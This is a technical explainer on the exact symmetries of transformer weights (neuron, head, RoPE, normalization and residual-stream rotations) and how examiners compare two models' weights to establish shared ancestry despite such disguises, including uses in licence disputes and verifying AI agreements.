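# Comparing neural network weights when neurons, heads, experts or coordinates have been rearranged

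## What is compared, and why identical models can have different weights

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model means multiplying and adding them in a fixed pattern. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Comparing two files directly can reveal a careless copy, but the same model can be stored in an astronomical number of different files. Someone can shuffle the units inside the network and rearrange every matrix that touches those units to match. The new weights look unrelated to the original ones but give the same output for every input. Any comparison meant to trace where a model came from has to allow for such changes.

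### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are decoder transformers, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation formally. In outline, the model first looks up each token in an embedding matrix to get a vector of d numbers. These vectors, one per token, are the initial state of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. Before each block, a normalization step scales the vector to a standard size and multiplies every coordinate by a learned number. After the last layer, the model applies a final normalization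 and uses a matrix to turn each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

| Symbol | Shape | Role |
|---|---|---|
| E | vocabulary size × d | embedding, one row per token |
| γ | d numbers | normalization scale, the learned multipliers |
| W_Q, W_K | k × d in each head | produce queries and keys |
| W_V | k × d in each head | produces values |
| W_O | d × k in each head | writes a head's result back to the residual stream |
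| G, U | m × d | gate and up matrices of the MLP |
| D | d × m | down matrix of the MLP |
| F | vocabulary size × d | unembedding, gives the final scores |

All matrices except E multiply a column vector from the left. An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. In each head, how well a token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value goes into the result. The block then adds the results of all its heads.

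The MLP matters most for what follows. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, write its gated form, which is widespread in language models, as

MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where σ is a fixed function acting on each number separately and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. There are m hidden neurons. Neuron number i consists of row i of G, row i of U and column i of D.

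### Some linear algebra

A permutation matrix P is a square matrix of zeros with a single 1 in each row and each column. The product PA reorders the rows of A, and APᵀ reorders the columns in the same way. The transpose undoes the reordering, so PᵀP = I, the identity matrix.

Like a permutation matrix, an orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, but its entries can be numbers other than 0 and 1. It rotates or reflects space and preserves all lengths and angles. Permutation matrices are a special case that only reorders the axes.

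Most matrices change the lengths of vectors. A matrix A maps the vectors of length 1 in the plane to an ellipse (in more dimensions, an ellipsoid). The half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of A, and the full list of singular values is the spectrum of A. Multiplying A by a rotation R turns the ellipse without changing the lengths of its axes, so RA has the same spectrum as A.

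Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction. It equals a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), the sum of the entry-by-entry products divided by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions. Two matrices can be compared this way once each is written out as one long list. For two unrelated random lists of n numbers centred on zero, the cosine typically lies within about 1/√n of zero, or about 0.0003 for matrices with ten million entries. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's mean from its entries.

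### Two neurons, swapped

Suppose an MLP has d = 2 and two hidden neurons, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Actual models mostly use a smoother curve, which would complicate the arithmetic without affecting the point. The input is x = (1, 1).

| | Original | Neurons swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of G | (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) and (2, 1) |
| Rows of U | (1, 3) and (3, −1) | (3, −1) and (1, 3) |
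| Columns of D | (1, 2) and (2, −1) | (2, −1) and (1, 2) |
| σ(Gx) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Ux | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
| σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux | (12, 2) | (2, 12) |
| Output | (16, 22) | (16, 22) |

Both outputs are 12 times the column (1, 2) plus 2 times the column (2, −1), added in a different order. The outputs match for every x, not just this one. The swapped model has weights PG, PU and DPᵀ. Because σ acts on each entry separately, its hidden vector is P(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), and Pᵀ then cancels P. All the parts of a neuron have to move together, though. Swapping only the rows of G changes the output in this example to (16, 2).

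Written out as a list, G is (2, 1, −1, 2) before the swap and (−1, 2, 2, 1) after it, so the cosine similarity between the two versions is (−2 + 2 − 2 + 2)/10 = 0. U and D also give 0. Before the swap, comparing the model with its copy would have given 1 for all three matrices. The Pearson correlation for G is −0.67, which differs from the cosine similarity because the four numbers have a mean of 1. In a real weight matrix the mean is usually close to zero and the two measures hardly differ. The singular values of G are √5 and √5 in both versions.

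The rows in this example were chosen to be perpendicular so that the cosine would be exactly zero. In large models, a shuffle brings the cosine close to zero even when the rows aren't exactly perpendicular. Each MLP in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden neurons. A random shuffle leaves one of them in place on average, so if the rows of G are otherwise unrelated, the raw cosine drops from 1 to about 1/14,336, or 0.00007. The number of possible shuffles for one layer has more than 53,000 digits.

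Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a functional symmetry as a change to the weights that keeps the output the same for every input and every setting of the weights. A change that keeps a particular model's output the same for every input is a function-preserving transformation. It is an exact symmetry only if it works for every setting of that architecture's weights. Reordering neurons is an exact symmetry. But if one row of G is all zeros, that neuron contributes nothing, and one can fill its column of D with arbitrary numbers without changing the output. This preserves that model's function but is not an exact symmetry, because it would change the output of most other models.

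### Shared ancestry and independence

An examiner compares the weights of a reference model, the suspected source, with those of an examined model, whose origin is in question. The aim is to determine whether the two models share ancestry or are independent. Training starts either from random numbers (the initialization) or from a saved state of an earlier model (a checkpoint). Two models share ancestry if their weights descend, at least in part, from the same initialization or checkpoint. They are independent if they started from separate random initializations.

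Zhu and colleagues explicitly count two models with different random starts as independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs (distillation). Zhang and Goldstein (2026) do the same in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*. They also count two models that began from the same random seed as related, although neither is a copy of the other.

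Initialization is the natural place to draw the line for weights because it fixes all the arbitrary choices, such as which neuron sits in which row, and ordinary training leaves them alone. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a property of the training algorithm, in that reordering the neurons and then training gives the same result as training and then reordering. Zhang and Goldstein argue similarly for rotations. The loss (the error that training reduces) does not change along a symmetry, so its gradient in that direction is zero and training does not move the weights that way. This argument is exact only under ideal conditions, which the popular optimizer AdamW does not fully meet, though Zhang and Goldstein report that their method still works on models trained with it for trillions of further tokens. A company that distils a competitor's model has arguably taken something worth more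 than a random seed, but that is a complaint about outputs or data, and it needs other evidence.

A fine-tuned model (one trained further from a finished model) mostly keeps its neurons in the same order as the source, whereas there is no reason to expect a shared order in two models trained on identical text from separate initializations. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained two models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture on the same dataset, with separate initializations and data orders, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. Four tests at each checkpoint gave sixteen p-values (the chance of a match at least as close between independent models). They were spread broadly, as expected for independent models, and the lowest was 0.027, which is unremarkable among sixteen. A trace of a model's initialization seems to persist even in its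 outputs. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) follows a model through one pass over a text corpus and finds that its checkpoints' outputs correlate more strongly with the outputs of its own initialization than a differently seeded model's outputs do. The correlation is weak and would be poor evidence on its own in a dispute.

Behaviour is a poor guide to whether models share ancestry. Zhu and colleagues measured how far various models' next-token predictions diverge from those of Llama 2, and CodeLlama, which descends from Llama 2, diverged more than Amber, which was trained independently. Distillation can also pass unusual traits between independent models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for a particular animal, then trained students only on number sequences the teachers had generated. When teacher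 and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students had a stronger preference than any control student. When they shared neither initialization nor data order, 19% still did.

### Who needs the answer

Zhu and colleagues name two uses for comparing weights. The holder of a model licence needs the comparison to show that a rival product descends from the licensed weights, and an auditor who tracks open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) needs it to find out what a given model descends from.

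An inspector might also check a developer's declaration that a model was trained from scratch, or in a stated run, though such inspectors exist mainly in proposals so far. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have data-centre operators declare what their chips are doing. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues work out what checking such declarations would take. Developers would declare their weights, data and training code in confidence, and a verifier would confirm that the declared models came from the declared training. One way is to re-run randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether they reproduce the declared results. Because a developer could forge records to pass this test, Baker and colleagues list further conditions, including that the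 initialization be verifiably random and that a model in large-scale use have a declared training history. They say it is unclear which conditions would suffice.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a developer could report one long training run as several short ones, each "initialized" with the final weights of the one before. To prevent this, he proposed requiring every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed, so that an inspector can check them later.

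All this depends on records from the time of training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) does too. It certifies a run through behavioural fingerprints and occasional replays, which adds little overhead for the trainer but requires their participation. Comparing weights is useful when such records are missing or not trusted, because the inspector needs only the finished model and a candidate for its source. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, cannot replace this comparison. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using hashes to confirm that the model a developer trained is the one it evaluated and deployed, and any mismatch is then a cause for concern. But a mismatch is no evidence about ancestry, because swapping two neurons changes the hash completely.

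Two runs from the same seed share ancestry by definition, even if each was trained from scratch, so the inspector has to rule out a common seed before treating a match as proof of a false declaration.

These methods also have inherent limits. They require a reference model, and finding that a model is independent of one candidate does not rule out the others, so no comparison can establish in general that a model was trained from scratch. The methods also do not measure training compute. Zhu and colleagues detect Llemma's descent from Llama 2 after what they report as 750 billion tokens of further training, and they would detect it just as well after a short fine-tuning run. A match also does not show which model was copied from the other, or whether both descend from a common ancestor.

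The examiner first lists the exact symmetries of the architecture, because a copyist can use them to change the weights without changing what the model computes. The examiner then either computes quantities that the symmetries leave unchanged, such as the spectrum of G above, or tries to undo the symmetries by aligning one model with the other. A similarity score is meaningful only after this step, and it still has to be compared with the scores that independent models produce. Zhang and Goldstein's procedure is a short example. It finds the rotation that best relates the two embedding matrices, looks for a permutation inside it, and calculates how likely so good a fit would be by chance. If such a fit would be very unlikely, the procedure goes on to the remaining matrices.

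## Listing the exact symmetries of the architecture

Nearly all the exact symmetries of a transformer arise where one matrix produces a vector, a fixed operation acts on it, and another matrix multiplies the result. Changing the vector's coordinates leaves the network's output the same if the change passes through the operation intact and the second matrix undoes it. The allowed changes therefore depend on the operation. A function that acts on each entry separately allows the entries to be reordered but doesn't allow the vector to be rotated, while the weighted averaging inside attention allows any invertible linear map.

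### Neurons in the MLP

The hidden neurons can be reordered as in the worked example, with a different permutation in each layer. If G and U have biases (constants added to their outputs), the biases move with the rows, but a bias on D stays in place. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same rule for the ungated MLP of the original transformer.

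A gated MLP also has a scaling symmetry. Multiplying row i of U by any nonzero number c and dividing column i of D by c leaves the output unchanged. Neuron i's hidden value is σ(gate) times the up value, so it is multiplied by exactly c, and the change to D cancels that factor. In the earlier example, doubling the row (1, 3) of U turns the hidden value 12 into 24, and halving the column (1, 2) of D gives 24 × (0.5, 1) = (12, 24), the same contribution as before. Zhu and colleagues list this symmetry with one constant for a whole layer, but the argument works for each neuron separately, which gives m free constants per layer. Since c can be negative, the sign of a row of U has no meaning without the matching column of D.

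The rows of G cannot be rescaled this way when σ is SiLU, the usual choice, defined as SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Near zero, SiLU(z) is z/2 + z²/4 plus smaller terms. Scaling a row of G by c changes this to cz/2 + c²z²/4 plus smaller terms. A change to U or D could undo this only if the new function were a fixed multiple of the original. That multiple would have to be c to match the z term and c² to match the z² term, so c = 1. GELU, another smooth curve, rules out rescaling for the same reason. ReLU, the σ of the worked example, allows it for positive c because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), and Zhao and colleagues list the resulting scaling among the known symmetries of older networks.

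Rotating the hidden neurons is not an exact symmetry of the MLP. As Bento and Seabra (2026) explain in *Gauge Quant*, SiLU acts on each entry separately while a rotation mixes entries, and the entrywise product of the gate and up vectors does not commute with a rotation. To make the model easier to store in few bits, they instead rotate the hidden vector with an extra multiplication while the model runs, which adds 3.2–5.1% to the MLP's running time. D then contains the inverse rotation. The weights of such a model can be interpreted only together with its code, so an examiner needs to read the code first.

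### Heads, values and outputs

An attention block adds up the results of its heads, so their order is arbitrary. Moving a head means moving its parts of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O together. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Reordering whole groups, or query heads within a group, still preserves the block's output, but moving a query head to another group generally does not. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads in 8 groups of four, which allows 8! × (4!)⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, orders per layer, compared with about 3 × 10³⁵ for 32 heads with their own key and value matrices.

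Inside a head there is a much larger, continuous freedom. For each token, the head computes

W_O (a₁W_V x₁ + a₂W_V x₂ + …)

where the a's are the attention weights and the x's are the normalized vectors of the tokens it attends to. Only addition and multiplication by single numbers happen between W_V and W_O. So the copyist can choose any invertible k × k matrix A and replace W_V by AW_V and W_O by W_O A⁻¹. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, include this general form in their account of attention symmetries and point out that positional encoding leaves it untouched. With a head size of 128, A has 16,384 free entries.

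Zhang and colleagues and Bento and Seabra consider only rotations here, which have 8,128 free parameters at this size. Bento and Seabra do so because standard training penalizes the sum of squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged. That is a good reason if the model will be trained further, but someone copying the model can also stretch or shear the values, and an examiner who allows only for rotations would miss this. Under grouped-query attention, all the query heads in a group read the same values, so they must share one A. Each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has eight such matrices, with 131,072 free entries between them.

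### What RoPE allows between queries and keys

Without position information, queries and keys would have the same freedom. A head scores token x's query against token y's key as (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y), so multiplying W_Q by A and W_K by the inverse of Aᵀ would cancel. RoPE (rotary position embedding) restricts this. It divides the k coordinates of every query and key into k/2 pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair j turns by θ_j per token, and θ_j is different for every pair. In the score, only the difference between the two positions remains:

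score = xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K y

Here τ is the key's position minus the query's, and R(τ) is the matrix that turns each pair j by τθ_j.

Suppose the copyist replaces W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by BW_K. The score stays the same for all tokens and distances only if AᵀR(τ)B = R(τ) for every τ. At τ = 0 nothing turns, so AᵀB = I, and B has to be the inverse of Aᵀ. Putting this back into the condition gives

AᵀR(τ) = R(τ)Aᵀ

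so Aᵀ has to commute with every rotation that RoPE applies.

Few matrices commute with these rotations at every distance τ. If we divide Aᵀ into 2 × 2 blocks, a block that carries pair j into pair i must give the same result whether pair j is rotated by τθ_j beforehand or pair i is rotated by τθ_i afterwards. Because θ_i and θ_j differ, only a block of zeros does this at every distance. A block that carries a pair into itself must commute with all rotations of the plane, so it must be a rotation by some angle φ combined with a scaling by some factor r. This leaves one free angle and one free scale for each pair. Rotating the pair by φ in both W_Q and W_K, while multiplying it by r in W_Q and dividing it by r in W_K, leaves the attention scores unchanged.

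With RoPE, a head of size 128 has 64 coordinate pairs, each with a free rotation angle and a free scale. That gives 128 free numbers, compared with 16,384 without RoPE. Tran and colleagues describe this freedom as multiplying each pair by a nonzero complex number. Bento and Seabra derive the 64 rotation angles but don't use them because so few would barely help with storage. Grouped-query attention reduces the freedom further because the query heads in a group must match their shared key. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) gives the rule for the scales in a Llama-style block, with one factor for each group, and *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives the overall count. Llama 3.1-8B has 8 × 128 = 1,024 free numbers per layer, while 32 ordinary heads without RoPE would have 524,288.

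This result requires every pair of coordinates to rotate at a different speed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that pairs with the same speed can be mixed with one another by any invertible complex matrix. Some models apply RoPE to only part of each head, and the remaining coordinates can be mixed with one another as freely as in a head without RoPE.

This helps an examiner, because pair 5 of a disguised head can only correspond to pair 5 of the original. However, some software packages pair neighbouring coordinates, while others pair coordinate i with coordinate i + k/2. If two files use different conventions, they must be converted to the same one before W_Q and W_K are compared.

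### A published rotation that fails on Llama

Zhu and colleagues list six transformations that an adversary could use to disguise a Llama-type model, and one of them conflicts with this derivation. That transformation multiplies W_Q and W_K in each layer by the same d × d orthogonal matrix, which acts on all the heads at once. Their proof that the output stays the same omits RoPE from the attention score and uses a single softmax (the step that turns scores into attention weights) for all the heads, so the orthogonal matrix is multiplied by its own transpose and cancels.

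In an actual Llama model, a d × d rotation of the queries and keys does not generally cancel, because it mixes coordinates from different heads and each head applies its own softmax. The rotation preserves only the sum of the heads' scores, which the model never uses. Even a rotation confined to one head must commute with RoPE to preserve the scores. For example, suppose a head has dimension k = 4, its two coordinate pairs turn by 1 and 0.01 radians per token, and the query and key are both (1, 0, 0, 0). At a distance of one token, their score is cos 1, or about 0.54. Exchanging the two pairs is a rotation of four-dimensional space, but it moves both vectors to (0, 0, 1, 0) and changes the score to cos 0.01, or about 0.99995.

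On Llama models, therefore, the transformation holds only if the matrix consists of separate rotations, one for each RoPE pair within each head. Zhu and colleagues report that the output of Vicuna, a fine-tuned Llama 2, diverges from Llama 2's by the same amount before and after their disguise (−10.874 on a log scale). A general query-key rotation would have changed that figure, so they cannot have tested the transformation as the appendix states it. The error barely affects their main point, that such disguises defeat certain earlier fingerprints. That point requires only a rotation of the residual stream and new normalization scales, both of which are sound.

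### Normalization scales

RMSNorm, the normalization step in Llama and most current models, computes

γ ⊙ x / rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying by γ entry by entry is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix Γ with γ on its diagonal. The next matrix, W, therefore acts on the normalized vector as WΓ. Folding means storing WΓ in place of W and setting γ to all ones. The normalization before attention folds into W_Q, W_K and W_V, the one before the MLP into G and U, and the final one into F.

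A copyist can replace a normalization's weights γ with ones, or with any other vector γ′ that has no zeros, by multiplying the columns of the following matrices by γ and dividing them by γ′. That gives d free numbers per normalization. A 32-layer model has 65 normalizations, which at width 4096 contain 266,240 numbers. A copyist can replace all of them without changing the output, even though these vectors are small, easy to extract and tempting to compare.

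### One rotation of the residual stream

After folding, normalization only divides a vector by its size. A rotation R preserves lengths, so rms(Rx) = rms(x), and the normalized version of Rx is R times the normalized version of x. *SliceGPT* (2024) builds on this property, which it calls computational invariance. The copyist makes three kinds of change:

- E becomes ERᵀ, so that every token starts as Rx instead of x.
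- The matrices that read from the residual stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V, G, U and F) each become WRᵀ.
- The matrices that write to it (W_O and D) each become RW.

Each reading matrix now receives a rotated vector, and its Rᵀ undoes the rotation. Queries, keys, values and hidden neurons are therefore unchanged. Each writing matrix adds R times its old contribution, so after every layer the residual stream is R times its old value. At the end F undoes the rotation, so the scores are the same.

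All layers have to use the same R because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. If one layer added its output in different coordinates, the sum would no longer be a rotation of the original sum. A method that uses a separate rotation in each layer has to insert an extra matrix into the residual path, and such a matrix is easy to find.

An orthogonal matrix R of width 4096 has 16,777,216 entries. The condition RᵀR = I imposes 8,390,656 independent equations, which leaves 4096 × 4095 / 2 = 8,386,560 free parameters. R has few parameters compared with the model, but applying it changes almost every number in every large matrix.

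Zhu and colleagues combine this rotation with new normalization scales. The normalization in their proof divides by the variance, which a rotation can change. Their conclusion still holds for Llama because Llama divides by the mean square, which a rotation cannot change. A rotated model with every γ equal to one would look suspicious, but the copyist can put in any plausible-looking γ′ after rotating, so an ordinary γ is not evidence that the model is unrotated.

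Scaling the whole residual stream is also an almost exact symmetry. Multiplying E, W_O and D by the same positive number changes the model's output only through ε, and this effect is tiny when the activations are large. Adjusting ε in the model's settings as well makes the symmetry exact.

### LayerNorm, and what remains if γ stays put

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and many other older models use, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate and then divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation commutes with this step only if it leaves that direction unchanged or reverses it. At width 4096, the rotations that meet this condition have 4095 × 4094 / 2 = 8,382,465 free parameters, only 4,095 fewer than with RMSNorm.

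A conversion that *SliceGPT* describes for networks trained with LayerNorm regains even those. It moves the mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, by subtracting the mean of each row of E from that row and doing the same for each column of W_O and D and for any biases they add. Every vector in the residual stream then has mean zero, so its standard deviation equals its rms, LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm, and any rotation is possible. LayerNorm's learned shift β has to move into the biases of the matrices that follow, so those matrices need biases. Because the conversion changes the architecture, an examiner should not treat a difference in normalization type as a sign of independence.

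All of this assumes that γ is folded into the neighbouring matrices. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which symmetries remain if γ stays a separate vector whose entries may move with the coordinates. Normalizing the rotated vector should then give the rotated result, so Γ′R = RΓ, or Γ′ = RΓRᵀ. Γ′ has to be diagonal because the model stores only a vector. If the entries of γ all differ, R can therefore only reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. Sweeney calls such a matrix a signed permutation. The entries of γ move with their coordinates but keep their signs. At width 4096, the number of signed permutations has 14,253 digits.

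Two coordinates can mix continuously only if their multipliers are equal in every normalization of the model. Sweeney checked five small public models from the Llama, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama families. Up to 345 coordinates had tied multipliers within a single normalization, but no two coordinates had equal multipliers in every normalization of a model.

With LayerNorm, flipping the signs of individual coordinates is not a symmetry. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and normalizes to (1, −1). Flipping the second sign gives (3, −1), which has mean 1 and also normalizes to (1, −1), but a symmetry would give (1, 1). The only remaining symmetries are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together, which also requires flipping the sign of the bias β.

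Much of the software for aligning models looks only for reorderings, so it misses sign changes. Sweeney applied known signed permutations to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and tried to recover them from activations. A standard method that ignores signs found 49.4–49.9% of the correct pairs, about the share of coordinates whose sign had stayed positive. Allowing for signs raised this to 100%. Sign errors also damage a working model. Sweeney moved an adapter (a small set of added weights) for a sentiment task to a relabelled copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy was 0.945 before the move, 0.944 after it when he transferred the signs, and 0.523 when he left them out.

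Ordinary fine-tuning mostly leaves these coordinates in place, as it does neurons. In the related checkpoints that Sweeney examined, 96.2–100% of coordinates still matched the coordinate in the same position in the source. If a copied model has shuffled or sign-flipped coordinates, someone probably changed them on purpose or used a tool that does so.

### Biases, tied embeddings and query-key normalization

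The rules extend to biases. A bias on a matrix that writes to the residual stream rotates with R, while a bias on a matrix that reads from it changes with the coordinates of the head or the MLP. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, rotate the query and key biases together with W_Q and W_K.

Biases add a few small symmetries. Attention weights sum to 1, so adding a constant to every value adds a constant to the output. If the model has both a value bias and an output bias, part of the first can therefore be moved into the second. In a model without RoPE, the key bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the key bias can take any value. With RoPE, the key bias does have an effect because it is rotated by a different angle at every position.

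Smaller models often tie E and F, meaning they use one matrix for both. Tying removes most of the freedom to rotate, because the final γ can no longer be folded into F without also changing the input embedding. If a rotation replaces the shared matrix E with ERᵀ, the scores stay the same only if ERᵀΓ′R = EΓ. The columns of E are independent in practice, so RᵀΓ′R = Γ, which is Sweeney's condition applied to the final normalization alone. Only signed permutations remain, apart from mixing among coordinates whose final multipliers are exactly equal. A copyist can get around this by storing E and F separately, but the examined model then has an additional large matrix and a changed setting, which are reasons to look more closely.

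Some recent models normalize each query and key, with learned multipliers for both, before applying RoPE. The overall scale of a head's W_Q or W_K then has no effect except through ε, so the two matrices can be rescaled independently. The freedom to rescale each RoPE pair moves to the query and key multipliers, and heads that share those multipliers must also share the scale. A pair can no longer be rotated by an arbitrary angle unless its two multipliers happen to be equal. In general, only quarter turns remain, with the multipliers exchanged where necessary. The symmetries of W_V and W_O are unchanged.

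Another symmetry exists only if the model's output is taken to be its probabilities rather than its scores. Adding the same vector to every row of F shifts the scores of all tokens equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues note for softmax layers in general. Anyone who uses probabilities to confirm that two models are equivalent has to allow for this shift.

### What happens when a computer does the arithmetic

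These symmetries are exact in algebra, but rounding can make the output change slightly on a computer. Reordering weights or flipping their signs doesn't change their magnitudes, but it can change the order in which the computer adds the same terms. Sweeney tested seven models in 32-bit arithmetic and found that no output score changed by more than 0.000128. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest change was 0.0000744. He also tested transformations that deliberately violated the symmetries. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which has LayerNorm, changed the scores by up to 105.8, and leaving added biases untransformed in TinyLlama changed them by up to 10.1. These changes are so much larger than the rounding errors that a short test in 32-bit arithmetic shows whether a proposed symmetry is real.

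Rotations and most scalings produce new numbers, which have to be rounded for storage. Scaling by a power of two is an exception because it changes only the exponent. In the common 16-bit format bfloat16, rounding can change each weight by up to about 0.4%, but these errors largely cancel. Bento and Seabra fine-tuned each of two models with and without their rotations and measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. In bfloat16, perplexity was the same to two decimals with and without the rotations, at 9.56 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B and 4.08 for Llama 2-7B. But they used a single stretch of 2,048 tokens, which is too coarse a test to reveal small differences.

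Coarser rounding has much larger effects. *QuaRot* (2024) uses residual-stream rotations to prepare models for 4-bit storage. In the original coordinates a few activations are far larger than the rest, and a scale wide enough for them leaves little precision for everything else. A rotation spreads them out. By default *QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same absolute value, but it also tried random rotations:

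| Perplexity | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B | Llama 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| 4-bit, Hadamard rotation | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
| 4-bit, random rotation | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |

Before rounding, the two rotated versions of each model compute the same function. The gaps in the table arise because 4-bit rounding depends on the coordinates, not because the symmetry fails. A model that is rotated and then compressed is therefore no longer an exact copy, and an examiner who recovers the rotation correctly should still expect some mismatch.

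*SliceGPT* instead rotates the residual stream to its principal components, the directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It then deletes the directions with the least variation, together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Only the rotation preserves the model's function. Both methods are ordinary engineering, so rotation alone is not evidence of concealment.

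The copy also stops being exactly equivalent once someone trains it further. If a row of U is ten times larger in the copy, its gradient is ten times smaller. But Adam-type optimizers take steps of roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's scale, so the row changes about a tenth as much relative to its size. According to the subtitle of *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, no standard optimizer treats such rescaled versions of a transformer alike.

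### The list

The table gives the counts for Llama 3.1-8B, which has width 4096, head size 128, 32 layers, eight key-value heads per layer, and separate matrices for E and F. If the output is defined as the raw scores, the model's continuous symmetries have 13,338,624 parameters in total, or about one for every 600 weights. The rotation of the residual stream accounts for 63% of them, and the value-output changes account for most of the rest. Mixture-of-experts models also allow whole experts to be reordered. These counts don't show whether a dense model has other symmetries.

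| Symmetry | Matrices changed | Conditions | Free parameters | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | G, U, D | any order, separately in each layer | none (m! orders per layer) | 14,336! orders per layer |
| Scaling neurons | U, D | gated MLP, nonzero factors | m per layer | 14,336 per layer |
| Reordering heads | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | with grouped queries, only whole groups and heads within a group | none | about 4 × 10¹⁵ orders per layer |
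| Changing the value-output basis | W_V, W_O | any invertible matrix, one per value head | k² per value head | 131,072 per layer |
| Changing the query-key basis | W_Q, W_K | RoPE with distinct speeds, no query-key normalization | k per key head (k² without RoPE) | 1,024 per layer |
| Replacing or folding γ | γ and the matrices that read after it | no zeros in the new γ; final γ only if E and F are separate | d per normalization | 266,240 in total |
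| Rotating the residual stream | E, F and all matrices that read or write | RMSNorm, γ folded, E and F separate, one R for all layers | d(d − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| Same, with LayerNorm | same, with biases | R preserves or reverses (1, …, 1) | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 | not applicable |
| Signed permutation of the residual stream | same, with γ reordered | RMSNorm; works with γ in place and with tied embeddings | none (2ᵈ d! choices) | a 14,253-digit number of choices |
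| Shifting the unembedding | F | only if the output means probabilities; E and F separate | d | 4,096 |

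## Checking how far behaviour fixes the weights

Every change on the list preserves the model's function. If some combination of these changes can always turn one network into any other that gives the same output for every input, mathematicians call the weights identifiable up to those symmetries. An examiner can only undo known symmetries, so a copyist who found another one could use it to disguise the copy. There are proofs of identifiability for several simple networks and for attention blocks on their own, but not for a complete language model.

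### Networks with tanh neurons

The oldest theorems are about tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A network with one hidden layer and one output computes

f(x) = c₀ + Σ cᵢ tanh(aᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's output, and neither does reversing the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Sussmann (1992) proved that if no neuron is redundant, these changes and their combinations are the only ones that preserve the output. A neuron is redundant if cᵢ is zero, if aᵢ is zero (its output is then a constant, which c₀ could supply), or if another neuron has the same aᵢ and bᵢ up to a common sign.

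In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Albertini and Sontag proved a counterpart for continuous-time recurrent networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, the result covers activation functions σ with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0 and σ″(0) = 0. SiLU fails the last condition because its expansion around zero has a z²/4 term.

Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, announced the theorem for tanh networks of any depth, and Fefferman published the full proof in 1994 as *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*. The function fixes the number of layers, their sizes and all the weights, up to reordering and sign flips, under these conditions:

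- No weight is zero.
- The biases are nonzero, and no two in the same layer have the same absolute value.
- The ratio of two weights leaving the same neuron is never a fraction whose denominator is at most 100 times the square of the receiving layer's size.

The proof allows the input to be a complex number. The function tanh is finite on the real line but infinite at evenly spaced points on the imaginary axis. The output of a first-layer neuron with weight w and bias b is therefore infinite at a row of evenly spaced points in the complex plane. Their spacing gives w up to sign, and their offset then gives b. The infinite points of the next layer's neurons accumulate around each of these points, and the pattern repeats with each further layer, so the number of levels of accumulation gives the depth. The condition on ratios makes it possible to distinguish overlapping rows. Without it, a row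 at the odd integers and another at the even integers would look like a single row at all the integers.

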